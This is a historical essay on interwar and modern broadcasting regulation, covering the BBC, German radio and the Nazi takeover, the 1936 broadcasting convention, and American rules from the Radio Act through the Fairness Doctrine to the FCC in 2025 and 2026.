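Churchill, the minister who had wanted to take over the BBC, became the best-known person it kept off the air. He had fallen out with his own party's leaders over India, and in February 1931 the BBC refused to let him broadcast on the subject. In 1933 J. H. Whitley, the BBC's chairman, told him that a parliamentary committee that advised the BBC on political talks had recommended against his talk. MacDonald, by then prime minister, had suggested the committee. Churchill, Lloyd George and Austen Chamberlain, a former Conservative leader, protested together that it silenced any MP whom the party managers had not nominated. The BBC let Churchill give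 his talk in 1935.

Churchill did speak on the BBC occasionally, in two series around 1934, on the navy in 1937 and on the Mediterranean in 1938. But he told a BBC official that year that he still felt "muzzled". Briggs calls it a national loss that the public heard him so rarely. The BBC's way of balancing the parties left out people who disagreed with their own party's leaders.

Balance between the parties was not secure either. In August 1931 MacDonald formed a National Government with Conservatives and Liberals but without most of his Labour colleagues. No Labour speaker broadcast between then and October, when the election campaign was under way. Six of the nine politicians who spoke just before the vote supported the government. In 1935 the BBC let the parties divide the time themselves, and they agreed on five talks for the government, four for Labour and three for the opposition Liberals.

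With the charter due to expire at the end of 1936, the government asked a committee under Viscount Ullswater to review the BBC. The BBC's main complaint was about money. By its figures, listeners had paid about £16.8 million in licence fees between 1927 and 1934, and it had kept about £8.7 million, or 52 percent, after collection costs, Treasury deductions, special subsidies and income tax. Ministers still had control over the BBC's budget even though listeners paid the fee, and a public AI provider funded by user fees could have the same problem.

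Musicians' organisations complained to the committee that too much came from London, and Ullswater told Adrian Boult, who ran the BBC's music, that some members wanted far more decentralisation. The BBC replied that it had 73 programme staff across its six regions and 78 in London. It was more worried about businesses that picked up programmes, often from foreign stations, and sent them to homes by wire. There were about 318 of these businesses in December 1934, with 192,707 subscribers, so the BBC did not control everything people heard, despite its monopoly.

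The committee reported in February 1936 and found no need for major constitutional change. The member who opened the Commons debate that April described the BBC as a political invention about as novel as the wireless itself (Hansard, 1936). *Broadcasting and Television Since 1900* (Gorham, 1952) lists new charters in 1936 and 1946. Parliament voted in 1954 to end the BBC's television monopoly, and a commercial rival went on the air in 1955.

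The length of Britain's lag depends on which event counts as the settlement's serious political test. If the General Strike counts, Britain had a working settlement in January 1927, five calendar years after radio arrived. But the strike took place under the company, before the corporation existed. The corporation first faced a change of government in 1929, when Labour took office and left the charter alone. Counting to that point gives a lag of seven years, and counting to the charter's renewal gives 14, the same as for American radio.

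### How much the charter explains

In May 1926 ministers had the legal power to take over the BBC. They held back because the prime minister thought a takeover unwise, the Cabinet was divided and a BBC manager was willing to avoid embarrassing them. The charter played no part, because it did not yet exist. The new licence kept the emergency power, which Mitchell-Thomson, who was also the minister in charge of emergency services during strikes, told MPs was "absolutely vital".

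The design did help in other ways. Because the charter lasted ten years, nobody had to renew it during the financial crisis of 1931, when the parties were at their most bitter. Having governors gave ministers a reason to stay out of arguments about programmes. The main parties also liked the arrangement, many Conservatives because they believed in public service and Labour because it welcomed public ownership. That agreement made the charter easier to renew, but it came from British politics rather than the charter's terms.

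The arm's-length principle worked less well against private pressure. An open order to ban a speaker would have caused a row in Parliament, so ministers had a reason to get the same result with a telephone call. The BBC's apparent independence protected them from blame. Reith complained in his diary during the strike that ministers would not admit they partly controlled the BBC, and that they "make me take the onus of turning people down".

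A monopoly also made a takeover simpler. An American government that wanted to control radio in 1927 would have had to deal with hundreds of stations, but a British one would have needed only to give orders to a single organisation. Britain depended on its ministers not wanting that control. Germany also had close state supervision of radio, and in 1933 its government wanted to control it.

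## Radio in interwar Germany and its neighbours

The German state controlled wireless before broadcasting existed. An 1892 law gave it authority over telegraphy, and in 1908 it extended that authority to wireless, according to the historian Horst Halefeldt (Studienkreis Rundfunk und Geschichte, *Mitteilungen*, 1980). The post ministry could therefore choose who went on the air, as the British Post Office could. Regular service began in Berlin on 29 October 1923. By the end of 1926 Germany had regional radio companies, a rule against partisan programmes and committees to enforce it. That took about three years, less than in Britain or the United States. In early 1933 the Nazis took over the whole system in a few weeks.

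Germany had only about 500 registered receivers on the first night of broadcasting, when the announcer reminded listeners that they needed a licence, according to the online source collection German History in Documents and Images. More than a million people had registered by the end of 1925, according to *Listening to the most delightful things*, from the Frankfurt art gallery Schirn. At the start of 1933 the post office counted about 4.3 million licences, or one for roughly every 15 people.

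### Private companies under state control

German officials had reason to fear radio after the revolution of November 1918, when a council of workers and soldiers tried to run the country's radio network outside state control. Hans Bredow, a director of the radio manufacturer Telefunken, attacked the council in newspaper articles and took part in the negotiations with it as an expert. He joined the post ministry in February 1919, and the ministry regained control of wireless two months later. Halefeldt argues that fear of another such revolt shaped radio policy until 1933, when the danger came from the right instead. Until 1923 the government barred private households from receiving broadcasts for fear that plotters would send out plans for a coup, according to the editorial commentary on Großmann's *The Radio Critic* (1926).

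The manufacturers Telefunken and Lorenz applied in May 1922 to run a broadcasting service. Post officials saw the confusion on American airwaves as a reason for the state to keep order, and asked the Interior Ministry to help vet what stations aired. They also considered sending programmes from one centre to audiences in halls, but the equipment wasn't good enough. That autumn they settled on regional stations and private receivers.

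According to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), the post office and private investors set up nine regional companies in 1923 and 1924, and these companies at first chose their own programmes. They went on the air before the post office had issued the licences it had promised them. Because the post office could still refuse the licences, Bredow was able to get a majority of the shares in the regional companies for a national holding company, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft (RRG). The post office owned most of the RRG. In mid-1926 Bredow left the civil service and ran German radio as the post minister's commissioner.

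Bredow used the radio companies' lack of a licence to take them away from their owners. In the United States, Congress kept licences short so that stations could not claim their frequencies as property.

### The rule against partisan programmes

Officials disagreed about what radio was for. Bredow described it as a cultural and economic force, and distrusted political programmes so much that he would consider even talks supporting the republic only under strict official control. Kurt Häntzschel, a liberal lawyer in the Interior Ministry, wrote in 1924 that radio was also a political factor of the first rank, and he wanted it to promote the democratic constitution. Bredow sidelined him, and the ministry gave its radio desk to Erich Scholz, a nationalist who later joined the Nazi party.

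In 1926 the national government and the states agreed on guidelines that required radio to serve no party and all news and talks to be strictly non-partisan. The broadcasting companies got their political news from a single agency, Dradag, in which the Interior Ministry had taken a majority stake. Each company also had a political oversight committee, on which the states held most of the seats. Although the guidelines didn't literally ban politics, the companies mostly avoided it. They aired concerts, plays, lectures, sport and the weather, and their local news included retail prices and police appeals for witnesses.

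Prussia, by far the largest state, wanted a bolder approach. On 23 December 1926 its government, a coalition of the parties that had founded the republic, gave its committee members extra instructions to strengthen the republic's authority and see that employers and workers got equal treatment.

The committees had less influence than their membership suggests, because Bredow and the RRG controlled budgets and strongly influenced appointments. In Hamburg, liberals and Social Democrats dominated the oversight bodies, but the company's director and its commercial manager both came from a conservative newspaper, and the programmes leaned conservative too. When money ran short in October 1930, Bredow told the companies' managers to consider fewer programmes and shorter hours. He said the press would object and they would have to wait until the objections died down.

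German radio had not always been short of money. Listeners paid 2 marks a month, and after the Second World War Bredow said the fee had been too high once Germany had a million listeners. The post office and the national budget took millions of marks out of the system, much as the British Treasury did with the BBC's fees. Halefeldt thinks this money could have paid for better programmes and more transmitters, and so given radio more political weight.

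German radio began to cover politics at the end of the 1920s. In 1929 nationalist parties and the Nazis organised a referendum on repudiating the Versailles settlement, and the government responded by broadcasting political news with a pro-government slant. Other parties could broadcast, but the Nazis and Communists could not. Adena and colleagues treat this as a sharp break. Halefeldt describes a more gradual opening, in which the series *Gedanken zur Zeit* ("Thoughts on the Times") started to cover politics in 1928 or 1929, while Carl Severing, a Social Democrat, was interior minister. By the early 1930s officials were saying that radio's foremost task was to make people feel better about the state.

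### The reform of 1932 and the takeover

Franz von Papen became chancellor in June 1932 without a majority in parliament and governed by presidential decree. According to the media historian Wilke, Papen removed Häntzschel, who by then headed the Interior Ministry's political section. On 20 July he deposed the Prussian government, which had been the main defender of pro-republican radio. That left Scholz free to push through a reform he had already drafted. The reform gave the state full ownership of the companies, moved more decisions to Berlin and committed radio to nationalist guidelines.

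The government also abolished the political oversight committees. It called this depoliticisation because it ended the parties' direct influence, but it also removed the only people outside the ministries who could object. The ban on Nazi speakers was already weakening, and Gregor Strasser, one of the party's leaders, gave a radio talk on 14 June 1932, before the July election.

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Bredow asked to leave his post the same day. The new government did not need a new law to use the radio, because Papen's ministers had already given the Interior Ministry control over it. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propagandist, wrote in his diary that the party could now call on all the resources of the state, including radio and the press.

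Goebbels became head of a new propaganda ministry in March. Its radio section had only five staff when Horst Dreßler-Andreß, a former actor and stage director, took charge in June. This small office could direct German radio because the RRG already ran the stations.

The Nazis sent two RRG directors, Heinrich Giesecke and Kurt Magnus, to the Oranienburg concentration camp, along with Ernst Heilmann, a Social Democrat who had shaped Prussia's radio policy. Bredow telegraphed Hindenburg and Hitler to demand that he be allowed to answer the attacks on Weimar radio or share his colleagues' fate. Police arrested him on 25 October and held him for almost 15 months. His trial for misconduct in office was meant to discredit the republic's radio, but he had already served the sentences he received, and a higher court partly overturned them in 1937.

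### How much radio changed the Nazi vote

Goebbels claimed in August 1933 that without radio "it would not have been possible for us to take power". Adena and colleagues tested claims like this with local election results. They needed to compare places where reception differed for reasons unconnected to politics. Comparing the votes of radio owners and non-owners would have been misleading, because the two groups also differed in income and much else.

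The researchers used the location and power of every transmitter to predict radio signal strength in each locality for every year from 1928 to 1938. They used the Irregular Terrain Model, which calculates how much a signal weakens over distance and uneven ground. A town behind a ridge, for example, would get a weaker signal than one at the same distance across a plain, and the ridge has no obvious effect on how people vote. The researchers also had actual subscription rates for 1931 to 1933.

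The second part of the design used the two changes in radio content. If radio influenced voters, good reception should have hurt the Nazis while the government controlled the content and helped them once Hitler did. The researchers checked both predictions using five parliamentary elections between 1928 and March 1933.

| Election | Political content on the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
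|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Little | 2.6% | – |
| September 1930 | Pro-government, no Nazi speakers | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| July 1932 | Mostly pro-government | 37.3% | – |
| November 1932 | Under the Papen government's control | 33.1% | – |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

As predicted, the Nazi vote grew less in places with a radio signal in 1930 and more in those places in March 1933. The researchers estimate that without radio in the 1930 campaign the Nazis would have won 4.1 percentage points more. That would have brought them within about two points of the Social Democrats, the largest party, who won 24.5 percent. The Nazis gained 15.6 points between 1928 and 1930. On this estimate they would have gained 19.7 without radio, so radio prevented about a fifth of the rise.

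After five weeks of Nazi control, radio added an estimated 2.9 percentage points to the party's vote share in the March 1933 election, about a quarter of its gain since November 1932. That is a large effect for five weeks, considering that the Nazis aimed that campaign mostly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

Radio affected other votes in the same direction. Where people could receive pro-government broadcasts, fewer supported the 1929 referendum and more voted to keep Hindenburg as president in 1932. Radio made no difference to Nazi party membership until the Nazis controlled radio, and then it increased membership.

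The main worry about the design is that places with good reception may have differed in ways that also affected the vote. Transmitters tend to be near cities, and Germans in cities and villages voted differently. To address this, the researchers compared each locality with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stayed the same there. They also compared different localities at a single date and got consistent results. Finally, they used the differences they could measure to judge how much unmeasured ones might matter, and the results suggested that hidden differences were unlikely to explain the findings.

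The most persuasive check is a placebo test. If places with good reception had simply always been less friendly to the Nazis, signal strength should also have predicted political outcomes from before radio carried political news, but it didn't. Some hidden difference between these places and others could still have appeared in 1929 and reversed in 1933, but it is hard to think what it would be.

The estimates of what would have happened without radio are less certain than the finding that reception mattered, because they assume that radio affected only the places that could receive it. People without sets still read newspaper reports of broadcasts and heard about them from neighbours, so the true effect could be larger. But parties might also have campaigned differently without radio, which the estimates can't account for.

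### Whether propaganda mattered

Historians have long disagreed about how much Nazi propaganda achieved. William Shirer, an American journalist who reported from Berlin in the 1930s, agreed with Goebbels that it was important in his 1960 history of the Third Reich. Clemens Zimmermann argued in 2006 that propaganda added little to the other causes of the Nazis' rise. He thinks Goebbels's boasts misled later historians into believing that it worked. The media historian Corey Ross found that Weimar radio and film reached a limited public and could deepen divisions between classes and between town and country, according to a Times Higher Education review of his book *Media and the Making of Modern Germany*.

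The vote estimates mostly support those who doubt that radio brought Hitler to power. His party's share of the vote grew from 2.6 to 37.3 percent while radio was working against it. He became chancellor after an election in which the Nazis had lost ground, because Papen and Hindenburg thought they could contain him. He gained control of radio by becoming chancellor, so it cannot have put him in office.

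Radio mattered more in the weeks that followed. In the March 1933 election the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won a little over half the vote, including about 8 percent for the allies. Without the 2.9 points the Nazis gained from radio, the two would have had about 49 percent, assuming none of those votes went to the allies. A government without a majority would have looked weaker, but it probably would not have fallen. Police had arrested the Communist leaders, the Nazis were attacking Social Democrats' meetings, and the Catholic Centre Party voted for the law that let Hitler rule without parliament.

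Elections after that do not measure public opinion, so Adena and colleagues used other signs of support. They counted Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, most of them after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. On average, places with better radio reception had more of both.

The average combines opposite effects in different places. Radio increased denunciations and letters most where hatred of Jews had a long history. The researchers measured that history by whether townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 and, separately, by the vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. Where a sizeable Jewish community had lived without such hostility, better reception was associated with fewer deportations and fewer letters.

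The finding about where propaganda worked best doesn't depend on using a massacre almost six centuries earlier to measure attitudes in the 1930s. The 1924 vote is a much more direct measure, and it gives the same result.

The backlash also helps show how the propaganda worked. Broadcasts can change people's minds, or they can assure people who already hate their neighbours that nobody will punish them for acting on it. Reassurance of this kind might have no effect in a tolerant town, but it couldn't make people there less willing to denounce Jews. The researchers conclude that at least part of the effect was persuasion, and that some listeners drew the opposite conclusion from the one Goebbels intended.

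### One system to seize

The German record suggests that keeping the Nazis off the air slowed them down, but how much is unclear because the government began its own political broadcasts at the same time. Listeners in 1930 heard officials defend the republic with no reply from the Nazis, and either change could account for some of the missing 4.1 points.

Hitler inherited a radio system that was already under central control. The post office had gathered the broadcasting companies under one holding company, and in 1932 the Interior Ministry took control of what they aired. The officials who made these changes were not working for Hitler. Bredow wanted order and revenue, and Scholz wanted radio to serve an authoritarian nationalist state. But each change removed somebody whose agreement a later government would otherwise have needed. By January 1933 neither Prussia nor the private shareholders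 had any say, and the parties had lost their seats when the committees were abolished.

The republic never passed a broadcasting statute, which also mattered. Radio policy rested on telegraph law, licence terms and an agreement between governments, so Papen could change it without a vote in parliament. A statute would have been some obstacle in 1932, but hardly one after March 1933, when Hitler's government could make laws by itself.

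A more decentralized radio system might not have held out against the Nazis much longer. Germany's newspapers had many private owners, yet the Nazis had closed all the independent ones by the summer of 1933, so scattered ownership delayed them by a few months at most. But the March election came only five weeks after Hitler took office, so it mattered which medium he could use at once. He had the whole radio network for those weeks, while the Nazis had to shut down the socialist and Communist papers one by one.

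Germany wrote its radio rules early, but it had no working settlement before the war if the test is whether the rules could survive a hostile government. West Germany built a different system after 1945, with the Weimar failure in mind.

### Italy and Austria

Italian radio was not independent to begin with. Benito Mussolini had been prime minister for almost two years when regular broadcasts began in October 1924, and his government gave a single company the monopoly. In 1927 it replaced that company with one under closer state control. Italy regulated radio as promptly as Germany did, but under rules written by a dictator's government.

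Austria also gave one company, RAVAG, a broadcasting monopoly, and regular service began in Vienna in October 1924. After Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss suspended parliamentary government in March 1933, RAVAG broadcast on behalf of his regime. Nazi officials in Munich answered with radio talks attacking him, which Austrians could pick up across the border.

On 25 July 1934 Austrian Nazis broke into RAVAG's studio in Vienna and made the announcer say that Dollfuss had resigned and that Anton Rintelen, a politician friendly to them, had taken over. The announcement was also the signal for uprisings elsewhere in the country. Other Nazis entered the chancellery and shot Dollfuss dead. The police recaptured the studio the same day, the army stayed loyal and the coup failed.

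Because radio was a monopoly, the plotters had to capture only one studio to reach the whole country. This let them spread a false report, but it did not make soldiers and police obey them. In Germany, the Nazis controlled the government as well as radio.

### The 1936 convention on broadcasting and peace

Governments could not control foreign transmitters through licences or monopolies. Radio Moscow had been broadcasting in German since November 1929, and by 1933 German stations were using cross-border broadcasts against Austria. That year the Assembly of the League of Nations authorised work on a treaty about propaganda. On 23 September 1936, in Geneva, governments signed the resulting convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace.

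The treaty made governments responsible for everything that stations in their territory broadcast, whether the speakers were officials or private citizens. Governments promised to stop broadcasts that incited people in another country to disorder or incited war against another member. They had to prevent and correct false statements that could harm international relations, if the people responsible knew or should have known that the statements were false. In a crisis, stations had to check their news about foreign affairs with special care. Members were to supply each other, on request, with material about their own countries for foreign stations to use. At Britain's suggestion, the conference recommended particular vigilance over programmes in languages that the broadcaster's home audience did not normally speak, since those were obviously meant for foreigners.

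The treaty's enforcement was weak. Members that couldn't settle a dispute by diplomacy were to go to an international court or to arbitration, according to the text reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1985), when that country joined. If they all agreed, they could first ask a League committee to mediate. Arbitration takes months or years, which is too slow to stop a broadcast from starting a riot the same evening. Belgium and Spain seem to have doubted that the procedure would be quick enough. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any right it had to jam foreign stations, and Spain, by then in a civil war, reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda by all possible means.

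The governments that most needed restraining stayed out of the treaty. Germany had announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933 and never signed. *Influence of Radio* (1936), in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, reported that Italy took a prominent part in the discussions but withdrew its delegation the day before the signing. Hungary refused to sign. The Soviet Union signed with reservations and did not ratify until the 1980s. The United States and Japan never joined.

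The treaty needed six members to take effect, so it did not come into force until 2 April 1938. Austria, which Germany had annexed three weeks earlier, had signed but not ratified it. Five of the first six members belonged to the British Empire, and the other was Denmark. By the outbreak of war in September 1939, twenty countries had ratified or joined, counting India and the British dominions but not colonies. They included Britain, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Scandinavian states.

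It's hard to find a broadcast that the treaty stopped. The treaty's members mostly had no wish to incite war against each other, and the ban on inciting war protected only members. Democracies also responded to foreign propaganda with broadcasts of their own. The BBC began its German-language programmes in September 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, about a year after Britain ratified the treaty. The treaty allowed this as long as the programmes were accurate and did not stir up disorder.

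The convention stayed in force after the war, but its membership changed. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1983, and several Soviet allies joined over the next two years. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left in the same decade. France explained that its 1982 broadcasting law, which had ended the state monopoly, did not appear compatible with the treaty. Without the monopoly, the French government could not easily promise what every station would air.

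## Rules on American broadcast speech, 1930 to 2026

Congress took seven years to decide who could run an American radio station. Regulators took 29 years to settle what a station could say on the air, and they abandoned that settlement in 1987. The difficulty began with the Radio Act of 1927, which required officials to judge whether a station served the public interest but barred them from censoring programmes or interfering with free speech by radio. It was hard to judge a station without looking at its programmes.

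### Two licences lost over content

John Brinkley, who owned the Kansas radio station KFKB, had no medical training but claimed to rejuvenate men by implanting goat glands in them. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Early Regulations*, he talked about the treatment on air for hours each day. Kansas withdrew his medical licence in 1930, and the Federal Radio Commission then refused to renew his station's licence.

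Brinkley appealed, arguing that this was censorship. In 1931 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. The judges took censorship to mean checking material before it is broadcast, and found that the commission had only taken note of his "past conduct". Brinkley built a new station in Mexico, where the commission had no authority, and broadcast from there until legal problems and a US–Mexican radio agreement stopped him in 1941.

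Few people would defend John Brinkley's goat-gland operations, which made it easy for the court in *KFKB v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931) to accept a very narrow definition of censorship. Four months later, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not bar a newspaper from publishing because of what it had already printed. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) uses this contrast to show how much less protection a station owner had than a publisher.

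The Brinkley ruling soon hurt a very different broadcaster, the Los Angeles Methodist minister Robert Shuler. His church station, KGEF, had a regular audience of about 600,000 and ranked fourth among the city's 20 stations in a popularity poll. In the late 1920s executives of the Julian Petroleum Corporation defrauded local investors of at least $100 million, and the courts dropped the charges because prosecutors had moved too slowly. Shuler blamed the district attorney, Asa Keyes, and the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix. Both resigned, and a court later convicted Keyes of taking a bribe from a Julian executive. Shuler also attacked Mayor George Cryer over ties to organised crime, and Cryer decided not to run again in 1929. Shuler's choice for mayor won, as did eight of the nine council candidates he backed.

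He made many enemies by attacking the Catholic Church, judges, the public library and the YWCA, which had allowed dances. Cryer sued him for defamation and lost. In the autumn of 1930 the Federal Radio Commission announced a hearing on whether to renew KGEF's licence, which gave his opponents a second chance.

A local restaurant supplier had made the complaint, but Nix volunteered as his lawyer, recruited a communications attorney from the East Coast and paid that attorney's hotel bills. The commission had always held such hearings in Washington, but it held this one in Los Angeles, where Nix could call dozens of witnesses, including Cryer. The commission's examiner normally questioned the witnesses, but this time he let the complainant's lawyers do it. Shuler had to prove at the hearing that his attacks served the public, whereas in a defamation case Cryer had needed to prove that Shuler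 had wronged him.

The examiner, Ellis Yost, thought Shuler had been "extremely indiscreet" but recommended renewing the licence. Shuler spoke for only three hours a week, and the station gave another 20 hours, mostly free, to groups such as the Boy Scouts and the Los Angeles Conservatory of Music. Nix appealed to the full commission, which overruled Yost in November 1931. It objected, among other things, that Shuler had convictions for contempt of court, had offended Catholics, had stirred up "political distrust and civic discord" and had used the word "pimp" on the air. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1932, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

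Samples and Matzko want to keep public interest rules off the internet, and they tell Shuler's story sympathetically. Some of his accusations rested on rumour. But the procedure should worry even his critics. Shuler had used his station to drive a man from office, that man then effectively prosecuted him, and the penalty was losing the station.

Two other stations survived because they had stronger supporters. The commission labelled the Chicago Federation of Labor's WCFL and the Socialist Party's WEVD as outlets for "propaganda" that served a narrow group. Both stayed on the air after national campaigns on their behalf, and the philosopher John Dewey spoke up for WEVD.

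### Father Coughlin and the broadcasters' code

Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest near Detroit who began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics during the Depression. CBS dropped him in 1931, so he bought time from individual stations and built his own network. Revolutions in Communication puts his audience at 16 million. He supported Franklin Roosevelt for president in 1932, later turned against him, and in 1936 backed William Lemke, the candidate of the new Union Party.

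The economist Tianyi Wang measured the effect of those broadcasts in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021). He collected data on the stations that carried Coughlin and used terrain to predict how well each county could receive them, much as Adena and colleagues did for Germany.

Wang found that one standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin, roughly the typical gap between a county and the average one, cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics, and it persisted after Coughlin left the air. Wang also compared the 1932 and 1936 votes, since Coughlin had changed sides between those elections, and the change in the vote confirmed the first result.

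A two-point effect did not change the result in 1936, when Roosevelt beat his Republican opponent by about 24 points and Lemke won less than 2 percent of the vote, but it would have been enough to decide a close election. The German estimates measure radio's total effect on the national vote, while Wang's measures the difference between more and less exposed counties, so they aren't directly comparable.

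Wang also found that places with more exposure to Coughlin in the late 1930s were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. By the late 1930s Coughlin was presenting the Nazis as a defence against communism. In November 1938, after Nazi mobs had destroyed synagogues and Jewish businesses across Germany, he excused the violence on the air.

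Coughlin didn't own the stations that carried him, so the government had no licence to take from him, and the broadcasters removed him themselves. In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the main industry group, adopted a code under which stations would stop selling time for controversial subjects, except to political candidates, and would instead give it away and share it fairly between the sides. Its stated reason was that selling time would let whoever had the most money dominate public debate. The code also banned attacks on another race or religion.

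The code was voluntary, but most of the stations that had carried Coughlin let his contracts lapse, and he was off the air in 1940, less than two years after he defended the Nazi violence. Broadcasters probably also wanted to keep regulators away from their programmes. In 1939 the FCC was considering its own guidelines, which, according to Samples and Matzko, would have discouraged "excessive suspense on children's programs" and favourable remarks about hard liquor.

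The code also let stations refuse to sell time to labour unions, which had nothing in common with Coughlin, on the grounds that they were controversial. In 1945, after the United Auto Workers complained about the Ohio station WHKC, the FCC ruled that a station could not have a blanket policy against selling time for controversy.

### From Mayflower to the Fairness Doctrine

Roosevelt had his own reasons to care about who spoke on the radio. By 1939 newspapers owned about a third of American stations, and by 1940 only a quarter of newspapers supported him. In December 1940 he asked the FCC's chairman, James Fly, when he would hold a hearing on newspapers that owned stations. Fly opened hearings in 1941 and froze newspapers' applications for the new FM licences. He ended the hearings after 17 days and did not ban newspapers from owning stations, but the freeze lasted another two and a half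 years.

That same year the FCC restricted what station owners could say, ruling that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate." The Yankee Network, which often criticised Roosevelt's policies, had applied in 1939 to renew the licence of its station WAAB in Massachusetts. The Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation, owned by a disgruntled former Yankee employee, applied for the same licence. The FCC renewed Yankee's licence only after the network promised to stop airing editorials.

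Samples and Matzko think it "awfully convenient" for Roosevelt that the Mayflower ruling punished a hostile network. The ruling also did little for debate in general, since many owners avoided opinions rather than risk their licences. In 1949 the FCC let owners give their own views again, provided that their stations also presented other views on the subject. This requirement and the duty to cover public issues became the Fairness Doctrine.

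Under the doctrine, the FCC judged a station's output as a whole and did not require equal minutes for each side. Someone who thought a station had covered only one side of an issue could complain to the FCC, identifying the issue, the broadcasts and the missing view. If the complaint looked sound, the FCC asked the station to respond, and the station could point to any other programme in which it had aired that view. If the FCC was still dissatisfied, it could tell the station to air the other side, although the station generally chose the speaker and the format. Under the stricter rules on personal attacks, a station had to notify the person attacked and offer time for a reply.

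Samples and Matzko say the FCC did not try to enforce the Fairness Doctrine until 1963. That year it announced that it would weigh listeners' complaints when renewing licences. It also considered the case of a small station in Cullman, Alabama, which had offered reply time to a group supporting a nuclear test ban treaty, but only if the group paid. The FCC decided that a station had to provide the time free if the other side said it could not pay. A station that sold 15 minutes to a political preacher might therefore have to give time away to his opponents, which made such programmes much less attractive to small stations short of money.

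The Supreme Court approved the FCC's fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Billy James Hargis, a conservative preacher, had used his radio programme to attack Fred Cook, who had written a book about Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate. The FCC ordered a station that had carried the attack to let Cook reply. The justices upheld the order because frequencies were scarce, and ruled that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the court refused to impose a right of reply on a newspaper.

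### How presidents used the doctrine

The Kennedy White House had secretly organised the group that asked for time in Cullman, the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban. The committee demanded free time from stations that broadcast criticism of the treaty and threatened to complain to the FCC if they refused. By the early 1960s a dozen right-wing commentators each had a network of a hundred stations or more, and Kennedy's officials wanted to weaken them. During the fight over the treaty, Kennedy appointed a new FCC chairman and told him that it was "important that stations be kept fair." The administration also arranged tax audits of conservative broadcasters.

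In 1964 the Democratic National Committee filed and threatened complaints to help Lyndon Johnson's campaign against Goldwater. It obtained about 1,700 free broadcasts in the last weeks before the election. Samples and Matzko find that in the 1960s the FCC enforced the stronger rules only against stations that aired conservative programmes, and that the pressure led hundreds of stations to drop those programmes. Some stations may also have had commercial reasons, but the effort to silence the programmes is well documented.

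Richard Nixon's staff studied what Kennedy had done and copied it. During the antiwar protests of October 1969, Nixon told them 21 times to act against network news coverage he considered unfair. Jeb Magruder, one of his aides, proposed a more systematic effort that included monitoring broadcasts and filing official complaints with the FCC, whose chairman had recently run the Republican National Committee. Charles Colson, another aide, met privately with the network heads and reported in 1970, "They are very much afraid of us."

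In 1972 Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House office for telecommunications policy, proposed that local stations be held responsible at licence renewal for bias in the network news they carried. Stations that complied would get longer licences and more protection against challengers. Newspapers and the networks objected fiercely, and the administration dropped the plan.

Colson got his results without any station losing its licence. Magruder's and Colson's memos are good evidence of what the administration wanted, though Colson had an incentive to exaggerate his success to his superiors. The networks' behaviour partly supports his claims. In 1970 they made the retired NBC anchor Chet Huntley apologise for telling an interviewer that Nixon's shallowness overwhelmed him.

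### Repeal in 1987

The fairness doctrine had supporters on the left and the right until it ended. Consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader relied on it to get their causes on the air, as did Phyllis Schlafly in her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. Accuracy in Media, a conservative group, and the National Rifle Association supported it well into the 1980s.

In 1985 the FCC published a report opposing its own fairness doctrine. It argued that Americans had many more sources of news than in 1949, and that fear of complaints made stations avoid controversy. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it. A peace group in Syracuse, New York, had complained about a television station's advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant. In August 1987 the FCC ruled for the station and used the case to announce that it would no longer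 enforce the doctrine.

The 1949 fairness doctrine came 29 years after radio's arrival and stayed in force for 38 years. If counted from its first enforcement in 1963, it came after 43 years and lasted 24. It did well on the tests for a working settlement. The FCC published it, used it against stations that resisted and won in the Supreme Court, and it survived several changes of party in the White House. It may have lasted partly because each party expected to use it.

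The repeal left other powers in place. The FCC still uses the public interest test to decide whether to renew licences. Stations must still offer equal opportunities to rival candidates, although Congress exempted genuine news programmes in 1959. The FCC also has a policy against deliberately distorting the news and a rule against hoaxes about crimes and disasters. By 2026 the United States had gone 39 years without a general rule on balance, longer than the rule had been in force.

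### The FCC in 2025 and 2026

Since his first term, Donald Trump has called for broadcasters to lose their licences over their news coverage. In January 2025 he made Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, the agency's chairman. Carr has since used most of the powers that remained after the Fairness Doctrine ended, along with the FCC's power to approve mergers.

A company that buys a broadcaster needs the FCC's consent to take over its licences. In July 2025 Skydance Media was buying Paramount, which owns CBS, and promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News. The FCC approved the deal two days later. Several companies, including Paramount, Nexstar (which owns stations) and Verizon (a phone company), also agreed to abandon their diversity programmes to win approval for deals, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station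 Licenses*.

In September 2025 Carr criticised remarks that Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night show on ABC, had made about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could act "the easy way or the hard way". Nexstar, which needed the FCC's consent to buy its rival TEGNA, soon announced that its ABC stations would stop showing the programme, though it denied that the FCC had influenced the decision. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back within a week.

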